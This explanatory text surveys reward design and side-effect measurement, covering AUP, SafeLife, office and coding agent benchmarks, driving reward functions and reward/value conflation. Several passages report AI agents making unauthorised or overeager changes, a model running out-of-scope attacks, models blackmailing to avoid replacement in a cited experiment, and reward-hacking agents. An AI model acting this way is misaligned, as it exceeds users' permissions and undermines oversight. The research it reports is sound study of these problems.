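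### How researchers set λ

Turner and colleagues say that λ can loosely express the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. If so, a company could use evidence to help choose λ, such as by counting how many of its last hundred reward functions left out something important. But it would have to decide what was important, and two companies with the same record could still disagree about how much lost work to accept for a given amount of protection.

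Experiments can at least show how an agent behaves at each value of λ. In the AUP tests, no agent with λ above 1 finished by reaching the goal, because finishing ended its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, and the penalty for that exceeded the 1 point it earned. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, but someone still has to decide how useful the agent must be.

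Krakovna and colleagues chose λ using both data and a score that represented the designers' true preferences. They tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever gave the best average on this score, which was hidden from the agent. In the original box level, the hidden score subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the level, the short route earns 45 on the visible score and 35 on the hidden one, while the detour earns 43 on both.

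A search for the best hidden score will therefore pick a λ large enough to make the agent take the detour. If the designers had subtracted 1 for the corner, the short route would have had a hidden score of 44, and the same search would have favoured a small λ. The data could determine λ only because the designers had already decided how much to subtract for a box in a corner.

A recent successor to AUP, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This improves on choosing λ by hand because the engineer no longer has to guess which λ will produce the rate she wants. She still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable and how many are tolerable, perhaps by asking people how much risk they accept.

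### SafeLife and larger worlds

These early results came from grids with a handful of objects. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in much larger environments. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley offered a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours' states, so a small disturbance can spread long after the agent has moved on. The agents they trained on the task reward alone did the task well but caused large side effects.

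AUP with random goals was impractical here because the agent would have needed too much experience to learn each goal's value. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) instead used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from the agent's observations during random exploration. In a pair of runs shown in Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the ordinary agent destroys green cells on its way through the level, while the AUP agent preserves them. This is encouraging because nobody chose the auxiliary goal to protect green cells.

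The researchers chose to score green cells, and they also chose when to score them. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife averages the state of the world over a number of steps after the agent has finished, so that the patterns can settle. Running the game longer would show whether the patterns had settled, but not whether a green cell deserves more protection than one of another colour.

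### Whether reversibility is free of values

Whether anyone can undo a change is a factual question, so an engineer might hope to use reversibility as a value-free measure of harm and protect the vase without deciding what it is worth. Turner and colleagues come close to this view when they write that AUP avoids side effects "without specification of what counts as a side effect".

One difficulty is that people want some irreversible changes and object to some reversible ones. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. In their formula, the agent breaks the eggs because the task reward outweighs the penalty, so the distinction between eggs and vases has to be built into the reward. A robot that locks a guest in the pantry for an hour and then lets her out has left the room as it was, but people would still object.

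Whether a side effect can be undone also depends on what the engineer records. If the robot replaces a broken vase with another from the same shop, a program that stores only "vase on table" will record a return to normal, while one that stores which vase it was will record a permanent loss. No action can be undone completely, because time has passed and the battery has drained. Someone therefore has to choose which differences to ignore, and she will presumably ignore the ones that don't matter to her.

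A defender of AUP can answer that it was meant to keep options open, not to measure harm, so that designers who are unsure what they want can correct the robot later. This is a better argument, and part of it is testable. If a robot's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, preserving its ability to pursue a few random goals should also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to avoid the side effect in their crate-pushing world. It is less clear that this would work in a house, where a random goal is unlikely to have anything to do with a guest's privacy. For more complicated worlds, they suggest using auxiliary goals related to the job, such as handling vases or cleaning, but choosing those goals requires designers to decide what the robot should take care of.

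### Counting unrequested changes by language-model agents

Companies now give language models tools to send email, edit files and run programs. In recent tests of these agents, evaluators have mostly listed the changes an agent may make and counted any others as side effects, instead of using a general measure of distance between states.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for side effects in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of permitted changes. A program replays the agent's actions, checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and flags any change that isn't on the list. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a technical fault that also has an open internal ticket. The reply is permitted, but four of the eleven models tested also commented on the ticket, which the benchmark counts as a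 violation.

Across all 2,211 runs, the agents met the user's goal in 89.2% and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Much of the overall rate came from deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two such emails. On those tasks, any change the agent makes before asking a question counts as unauthorised, and 38.8% of runs included one. On the other tasks, the rate was 8.4%. A test with more ambiguous requests would probably produce a higher overall rate for the same models, so 15.2% isn't an estimate of how often agents would make unauthorised changes in an ordinary office.

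Coding agents can do more damage. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios around harmless requests. In a typical one, the agent has to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A run counts as overeager if the agent triggers at least one predefined trap, for instance by deleting the passwords. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only after checking that a scripted reckless agent would trigger traps that a scripted cautious one would not. The benchmark is therefore good for comparing agents but, like the office tasks, provides little evidence of how often accidents occur in normal use.

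Rates of overeager behavior ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and the software around the model often affected them more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, a program that tends to ask before continuing. A developer who wants fewer unrequested changes may therefore gain more from changing the permission system than from changing the model.

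Another benchmark, from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), pairs a permitted way of doing each of 648 tasks with a tempting forbidden shortcut. On 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without a violation, so the agents could usually have done the job properly. Models also differ in how often they take much more serious actions. In simulations with the models' safeguards switched off, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of a security test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

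An evaluator can also miss changes by looking in the wrong place. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents that look for security flaws and succeed by submitting a hidden piece of text called a flag. Its evaluators read the full record of each run and found 331 additional violations in runs where the agent submitted no flag. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that agents in MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system, receive confirmation that their changes have gone through when no record has changed, so side effects can't be counted from the state of those records.

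### Where the evaluator draws the scope

People could reasonably disagree about the comment on the ticket in the complaint task, since a manager might be glad of it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tests how much such disagreements matter by applying different rules to the same 2,211 runs. Under its default rule, 15.2% of runs contain a violation. The figure falls to 13.3% if the rule forgives every extra change to an item the user had already let the agent change. It falls to 7.6% if the rule counts only changes that people outside the workspace can see, which would exclude the ticket comment.

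The ranking of the models was more stable than the rates. Even when only externally visible changes counted, it had a correlation of 0.83 with the default ranking. So a buyer may not need to decide which changes count as side effects before choosing the more careful of two models, but does need to decide that before judging whether a model is careful enough.

The benchmark's developers also asked three people to judge 106 possible changes without seeing the official answers. For 28 of them, neither "authorised" nor "not authorised" got a majority. For the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times and was more lenient the other six. A larger survey could establish more precisely what people think a request permits, but not whether an agent should follow the majority or the stricter rule when people disagree.

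Results also depend on whether the evaluator tells the agent what the user has allowed. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. For one model, GLM-4.6, removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 0% to 17.1%. They argue that when a prompt states the scope, the test measures whether the agent can follow a written rule rather than work out the limits for itself. The size of the effect is uncertain because they chose those scenarios by hand, and the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they varied four other features of the scenarios at the same time.

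Even with an agreed boundary, a developer has to decide how much useful work to give up to stay within it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested an instruction telling agents to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. On 115 of the harder tasks, this cut GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorised changes from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share of tasks where it met the goal fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. For every hundred tasks, the developer loses about 17 successes and avoids about 13 runs with a violation. If a success is worth 1 point, the instruction is worth adding when avoiding a violation is worth more than about 1.3 points. A team whose agent leaves stray comments on internal tickets might put the value below that, while a law firm whose agent could email the opposing side would put it far higher.

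## Checking weights against what people accept

The law firm and the team with the stray comments would put different values on avoiding a violation, but either could test a proposed weight before using it by working out what it implies and asking the people it is meant to serve whether they accept that. For example, the household's weight of −10 on a broken plate implies that the robot should carry the plates in a stack as long as it drops fewer than about 3.4% of stacks. If the residents say they wouldn't allow stacking even at 2%, then −10 is too small a penalty to represent their preferences.

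Self-driving cars are a well-documented example, and the main weight at issue is the penalty for a collision. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on training cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function and training set-up. They also proposed eight checks for flaws in a reward function, three of which compare the function with what people want from a drive.

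### Rewards for driving habits

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded or penalised how a car drove instead of the results of the drive. Cars lost points for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or having the turn signal on. Some gained points for overtaking.

Such a weight would be hard to check by asking passengers. A passenger has no particular view about being 30 centimetres off centre, unless it makes a collision or an uncomfortable ride more likely. A designer who penalises it is predicting that it does, and may be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

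Designers add these terms because a car that gets feedback only when it arrives or crashes learns slowly. Some ways of adding such hints provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that gave hints discussed such a guarantee or separated the hints from the results the researchers cared about. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most common reward terms, along with collision penalties.

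### A crash compared with a parked car

People find it easier to compare two drives than to score them. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed, without running a survey, that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. For nine of the ten papers they studied closely, they could estimate how the reward function would score both cars. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. The table shows five of the nine.

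| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the last row, Knox and colleagues print −515.71. The formula and speed they give yield about −2,342, which also matches their final result.)

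In the CARLA example, the car earned 1 point for each metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues describe the function, the car lost 0.00002 points for crashing, equal to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, and another 2 points for leaving the lane. A car that crashed after 500 metres therefore kept nearly all the points it had earned. In the 2020 example, a parked car did badly because it lost points every second for not moving at the desired speed.

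These scores are estimates. When a paper didn't give the length of a trip, for instance, Knox and colleagues usually assumed one kilometre. One of the seven functions also came from a racing video game, where crashes don't injure anyone.

Some later reward functions have a similar weakness. The basic function in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 200 for a collision and adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step. At 8 metres per second, the car gains enough points in about 25 steps to offset a crash. The full version also subtracts 200 for each step in which the car is too close to hitting something ahead, so the total penalty for many crashes is more than 200. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives any stretch with a collision a total score of −5,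 so progress within that stretch can't make up for the crash.

A reward function can score a crash below a parked car and still penalize the crash far too little. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a choice between two behaviours shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. If a parked car scores 0, crash scores of −1 and −1,000,000 are both consistent with preferring the parked car.

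### Indifference points

To find out how low the crash score should be, one can ask how much risk people would accept in order to arrive. Suppose a car can either stay parked or attempt a trip that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash. Let G be the total score of a drive. The two options score the same when

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Solving for p gives

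p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

This is the indifference point. Driving scores better than parking if the car succeeds more often than this, and worse if it succeeds less often.

Few people have a view about p, but they may have one about how far a car should travel between collisions. At the indifference point, a car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the usual distance. So

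kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

Suppose the trip is 1 km long, staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 1 and crashing scores −1/3. Then p is (1/3)/(4/3), or 0.25, which means one successful trip for every three crashes. The car travels 0.33 + 0.5, or about 0.83 km, per collision. With these scores for parking and arriving, a crash score of −c gives c + 0.5 km per collision. People who would tolerate one collision per 100,000 km therefore need a crash score close to −100,000. A crash score of −100 allows a collision every 100.5 km, even though the penalty is 100 times the reward for arriving.

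Knox and colleagues applied this check to the two reward functions that had ranked the crash below the parked car. For the intersection, p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, so driving scores better than parking if the car crosses safely about five times for each crash. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this means one collision every 0.11 km. For the crowd, it is one collision every 1.02 km.

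For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the age group's ordinary rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for driving in a crowd, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers would score as well by driving as by parking. The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, but unreported scrapes are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

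This doesn't mean the researchers cared so little about collisions. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. A large collision penalty can get in the way, because a car that still drives badly will score best by never moving, and then it can't learn. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, but the designer still has to decide what that value is. Five years later, Kharyal and colleagues wrote that reward design is still often an informal process of trial and error.

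### Later ways of measuring agreement

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) compared rankings using a single number. A person ranks several drives, and the designer checks whether the reward function orders each pair the same way. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

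In the paper's example, a safe trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash then scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than staying parked. A person who would rather stay parked than take that trip disagrees with the reward function about one of the six pairs. Agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. To match her ranking, the crash score would have to be below −90. But every pair counts equally, so a function that gets a trivial comparison wrong can also score 0.67, and the designer has to check which pair caused the disagreement.

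Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, who chose between pairs of reward functions for a simulated agent that needs food and water. They picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the measure, 93% with it, and 95% with both the measure and a chart of the rankings. The measure seems useful for comparing reward functions, though the study was small and its setup was easier than usual. The "expert" ranking came from the simulated task's own performance score, so nobody had to spend time producing it and it had none of a real person's inconsistencies.

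Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose finding the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical outcomes. The procedure picks each question so that either answer rules out a large share of the remaining possible weights. For a single unknown weight between 0 and 100,000, if each answer halved the range, 17 answers would narrow it to within 1 point. Shi and Knox report no experiment. Their method assumes that the answers are consistent, and they leave open whether a human expert or an algorithm provides them.

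Some researchers already use a model in place of a human rater. *RDA* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent designs reward functions, and evaluates it by having GPT-4.1 rate how well videos of the trained behaviour match the written instruction. This is cheap and repeatable, but it measures agreement with GPT-4.1. Researchers would have to compare the model's ratings with people's before treating the model's ratings as evidence of what people accept.

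### Whose tolerance counts

Knox and colleagues use the law as a rough guide to the risk Americans accept. American law forbids drunk driving but lets 16-year-olds drive, so the acceptable rate of collisions might lie between the rates for those two groups. This is weak evidence, since legislators may let teenagers drive because people have to learn at some age, not because they would accept every car on the road crashing as often.

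The people affected also have different interests. Passengers and pedestrians both bear some risk, but only the passengers benefit from the trip. Suppose surveys found that passengers would accept one collision per 50,000 km and pedestrians one per 500,000 km. On the 1 km trip above, the crash score would be about −50,000 for the passengers and −500,000 for the pedestrians. Even if the surveys were accurate, a designer would still need a rule for combining the two groups' answers, and people can dispute the rule. She can't look the answer up in a safety standard either. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found none with a definition of safety that designers could use in a reward function.

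Some disagreements about tolerance come from factual mistakes, like the resident's belief that her plates were antiques, and a researcher can correct those. But even well-informed people may accept a risk that others think they shouldn't. For example, a town might tolerate a dangerous junction for decades. A critic can agree that most residents know the accident figures and accept the junction, yet still argue that the town should rebuild it.

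### The value of a statistical life

Economists have done the most to measure weights of this kind. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the results of a drive in money, so that a designer can add them up without choosing separate weights. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to compare the benefits of safety measures with their costs. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million for 2020.

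The figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists estimate such amounts from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs, or by asking people in surveys what they would pay.

The estimates vary a lot. In 2013 the same department recommended $9.1 million and advised analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used surveys to recommend a range of $1.5 million to $4.5 million in 2012, measured in 2005 dollars.

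These differences would greatly change the collision rate at which a car's trip is worth making. Suppose that completing a 1 km trip is worth $1, that one collision in 200 kills somebody, and that injuries and repairs cost nothing. (All three assumptions are invented.) At $11.6 million per death, the average collision costs $58,000, so the trip is worth making if the car has less than about one collision per 58,000 km. At $3 million per death, the limit is one per 15,000 km.

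Better data could narrow the range. Wages are a poor guide to the risk workers would willingly accept if those workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are or have no safer job to move to, so economists can look for workers who know the risks and have alternatives. In surveys, people often offer almost as much for a small reduction in risk as for one several times larger, so economists can explain the probabilities more clearly.

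Other objections would remain even if the measurements were perfect. Rich people can pay more for safety than poor people, so using each group's own figure would mean spending less to protect the poor. An agency can avoid this by using a single national figure, but it does so because it thinks that is fair, which wage data can't show. Wages also reflect risks that workers accept for themselves in return for pay, while pedestrians aren't paid for the risk of being hit by a car.

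A common complaint is that nobody would agree to die for $11.6 million. Defenders of the method reply that the figure applies only to small changes in risk, spread over many people. They add that governments can't avoid weighing lives against money. An agency that turns down a $5 million crash barrier that would save one life has limited what it will pay to save a life, whether or not it writes a number down. This is a good argument for stating the weight openly, but it doesn't show that what people are willing to pay is the right weight.

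### Prohibitions and prices

Some people object to any trade-off at all, like the guest who refused to trade any of her privacy for delivered plates. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, develop this objection into an argument about training by reward. They don't object to trade-offs involving collision risk, and say that people arguably want a self-driving car to accept small risks to make progress, as human drivers do. But they think rules against fraud or breaking a confidence work differently.

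One example is an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email and must not reveal the private messages it handles. Under this rule, the agent shouldn't treat closing the deal as a reason to leak a message, not even as a weak reason that confidentiality outweighs. Another rule may still override this one, for instance if a message reveals a threat to somebody's life.

Baum and colleagues argue that training by reward can't teach a rule of this kind. Such training changes an agent's behaviour only through rewards, and a reward can represent a violation only as a penalty. An agent that weighs penalties against gains will break the rule whenever the gain is large enough. The training process also penalises only the violations it detects. If it detects one leak in ten, a penalty of 1,000 averages 100 per leak.

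A developer who knew the largest possible gain could set the penalty above it, but Baum and colleagues answer that agents in use meet larger stakes than they met in training. They cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who put sixteen models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to reach their goals or avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and the models' written reasoning included statements that this was unethical. This result is consistent with the models breaking the rule because the gain outweighed the penalty, but also with their having learned the rule badly. Because the scenarios left no honest way to succeed, the experiment doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary work. Later models from one developer reportedly score zero on the same test. Baum and colleagues take this as evidence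 only about situations where somebody would notice.

The best reply is that a developer can impose a rule as a constraint instead of adding it to the objective as one more term in a sum. The system then maximises its task reward only among policies that keep violations below a limit. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, handles harmlessness this way. Baum and colleagues object that it enforces the limit through a penalty, which training raises or lowers until the limit holds on average. Enough task reward can therefore still outweigh any single violation.

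A lexical ordering is stricter. The system compares its options on the rule first and considers the task only to break ties, so no deal, however valuable, can make up for a leak. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a driving reward that ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort, along with a formal check that other rewards can't compensate for a safety penalty. Baum and colleagues concede that a strict ordering stops gains from outweighing the rule, but they note that it fixes the same priorities for every situation, that practical methods follow it only approximately, and that it covers only detected violations.

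Strict ordering also works badly when every option carries some risk. Any trip has a small chance of a collision, so a car that put safety strictly first would never drive. The designer could let progress count once the risk falls below, say, one collision per 100,000 km, but she would then have to justify that limit, just as she would a penalty.

Ruling out particular actions is easier. Baum and colleagues would hold any message the email agent writes to an unapproved recipient until a person allows it. The agent then can't send the message on its own, however much it would gain by doing so. It could still paraphrase a secret in a message to an approved recipient, and catching that would require a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. A stricter classifier would stop more leaks but also delay more harmless messages, so the developer has to decide how much delay to accept for each leak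 prevented.

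## Separating means from ends in learned rewards

People choose partly by what they expect to happen, so a reward model trained on their choices can treat their expectations as goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them more, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and chose them because she believes they are healthier.

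If Alice eats vegetables for the taste, eating them is a terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake. If she eats them for her health, it is an instrumental goal, something she wants because she believes it leads to something else. A nutritionist could show Alice that this belief is wrong, but has no comparable way to show her that she is wrong about the taste.

Suppose Alice gives the taste of ice cream 3 points and the taste of vegetables 1, and believes vegetables also have health benefits worth 4 points. Vegetables then total 5 points to ice cream's 3, and by the Bradley–Terry formula she picks them 88% of the time. A reward model trained on her choices to score meals will learn the two-point difference. If a trial then shows that vegetables do nothing for her health, Alice will want the ice cream, but the reward model will keep favouring vegetables until someone retrains it on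 new choices.

De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a general version of this sum. An outcome's value to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference she expects it to make to everything else she cares about. In one of the paper's examples, Miriam wants a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid the flu. An assistant that records how much she wants the vaccination, but not why, can't predict that she would lose interest if she learned she was already immune. People can also be wrong about what they are choosing. In another example, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, possibly because he thinks it contains tuna.

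### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates reward and value when it gives a state credit for the rewards that people expect to follow it. In their definition, a learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value function V if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V,

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the degree of conflation. When β is 1, the learned reward is simply the value function. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best.

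Their example has three states. An agent in the common state can try to move to the instrumental state, but succeeds with only a small probability at each step. From the instrumental state it can either stay put or move on to the terminal state, which returns it to the common state. Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step and the rewards are as follows. (The values are relative to the common state.)

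| State | True reward | Faulty proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |

An agent that pursues the terminal goal spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average.

The proxy differs from the true reward only in giving a reward of 1 for the instrumental state. Under the proxy, a full round earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step, so an agent trained on the proxy will stay there. Its average true reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get. Staying becomes the better option under the proxy once the reward for the instrumental state exceeds about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal.

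A degree of conflation of about 6% is enough to produce this result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the three-state example, for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the agent will end up with an average of −1 if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. Slight conflation does not have this effect in every environment. If the agent left the common state half the time instead of 1% of the time, with the same rewards, it would stay in the instrumental state only if the degree were about 63% or more.

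A designer can therefore check the environment for two warning signs. One is a highly rewarded state that the agent can't visit often. The other is a state that the agent can visit any number of times and that people value as a step towards something better, though it earns little reward in itself.

### What one-step comparisons recover

The proxy above was a made-up example, but ordinary reward learning can produce a worse one if it makes the wrong assumption about how annotators compare short clips of behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) suggests that an annotator adds the rewards she sees in a clip to the value she expects from the state in which it ends. Someone comparing two stretches of a chess game, for instance, will look at who is likely to win from each final position. The standard method assumes that annotators count only the rewards in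 the clip.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can turn out to be the value function plus a constant when annotators count the value of a clip's end state but the training program assumes they only add up rewards. This happens if every comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The starting state's reward is the same for both clips, so the annotator's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The program scores each clip by adding the fitted rewards of its states, so the starting state cancels out there too. The program can therefore match her choices only by giving the end states fitted rewards that differ by as much as their values do.

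In the three-state example, the fitted rewards would be the numbers in the last column of the table. The terminal state's reward would be only 1.2 points higher than the instrumental state's. An agent could earn 18.6 points per step by staying in the instrumental state, but about 0.4 by completing rounds.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, choices that follow the logistic formula exactly, and comparisons that link all the states in a chain. The first assumption is far from realistic. With a gap of 18.6 points, an annotator would prefer remaining in the common state about once in 120 million comparisons, so any real dataset would show only that the gap is large. But a large gap is enough to keep the agent in the instrumental state. Longer clips should produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, though even 6% value can be too much.

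Some evidence comes from an experiment, described by Marklund and colleagues, in which Borja Ibarz and others (2018) trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward gave the agent credit for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

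Marklund and colleagues think something similar could happen with an AI therapist for obsessive–compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then gradually extend the time. A reward learned from transcripts might give credit for each short abstention. Since a cured patient stops coming, the system could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise than by curing the patient. This case is hypothetical, and a company would probably notice and correct the problem, though the system might then repeat another intermediate step instead. They also say that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, so the 6% figure shouldn't be applied beyond the example it came from.

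### Bonuses that do no harm

Not every mixture of means and ends changes what an agent does. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses a designer can safely add to a reward function. She first gives each state a number Φ, called its potential. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives

bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the task. Over a whole run, each potential the agent gains is subtracted again at the next step. The total bonus depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which one is best. This holds for endless tasks with bounded potentials and a discount factor below 1, and for tasks that end if the final state has a potential of zero. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: for any bonus that can't be written in this form, there is some environment and some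 reward function for which it changes the best policy.

The household robot could collect its gripper bonus repeatedly from the same plate. If the engineer instead gives "holding a plate" a potential of 0.2, then with no discounting the robot gains 0.2 when it picks the plate up and loses 0.2 when it puts it down. This still encourages the robot to pick up plates but gives it no net reward for repeating the action.

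The value function is safe when used as a potential. In the three-state example, an agent that stays in the instrumental state would receive −1 + 18.6 − 18.6 = −1, which is the true reward. Conflation causes trouble because it gives the agent the 18.6 at every step it spends in the state, not just once for arriving.

The same theorem limits what anyone can learn about a person's wants from their behaviour. Two reward functions that differ only by such a bonus make the same behaviour optimal, so nobody can tell them apart by watching a person who always acts optimally. This uncertainty is harmless if the developer only wants an agent that behaves well in the same environment, but it matters if she wants to read the learned reward as a list of what the person cares about, because the behaviour doesn't determine whether "holding a plate" belongs on that list.

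How much remains unknown about a reward function depends on the kind of data used to learn it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse several kinds, including expert demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each, they describe mathematically the set of reward functions that would fit even unlimited data equally well. They then ask whether the differences within that set matter for how the developer plans to use the reward.

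Suppose a resident knows that 5% of stacks of plates get dropped, and she always carries her plates one at a time. With the other weights fixed at +1 and −0.5, her behaviour shows only that she puts a penalty of more than 6.5 on a broken plate. Penalties of 7 and 7,000 fit equally well, and watching her for longer would not distinguish them. If she instead chooses single plates in 67% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 0.7 points between the two methods, which implies a penalty of 10. The comparisons reveal more than the demonstrations, but only if her inconsistency follows the formula. A developer can check this by testing whether the same penalty predicts her choices at other drop rates.

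### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a goal

These limits assume that people pursue their goals fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and find a deeper problem. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns her reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer has to infer both from her behaviour.

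Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Alice's choice of vegetables fits equally well with a good planner who likes vegetables, a perverse planner who hates them and always picks what she likes least, and a person who doesn't care what she eats and picks vegetables out of habit. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows exactly what Alice would do in every situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits Alice's behaviour makes its shortfall in reward at least half of the worst possible.

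Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. They show that some absurd explanations are among the shortest. One is that Alice always maximises her immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. The perverse Alice is also about as simple as the sensible one, because her program needs only two extra minus signs. These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

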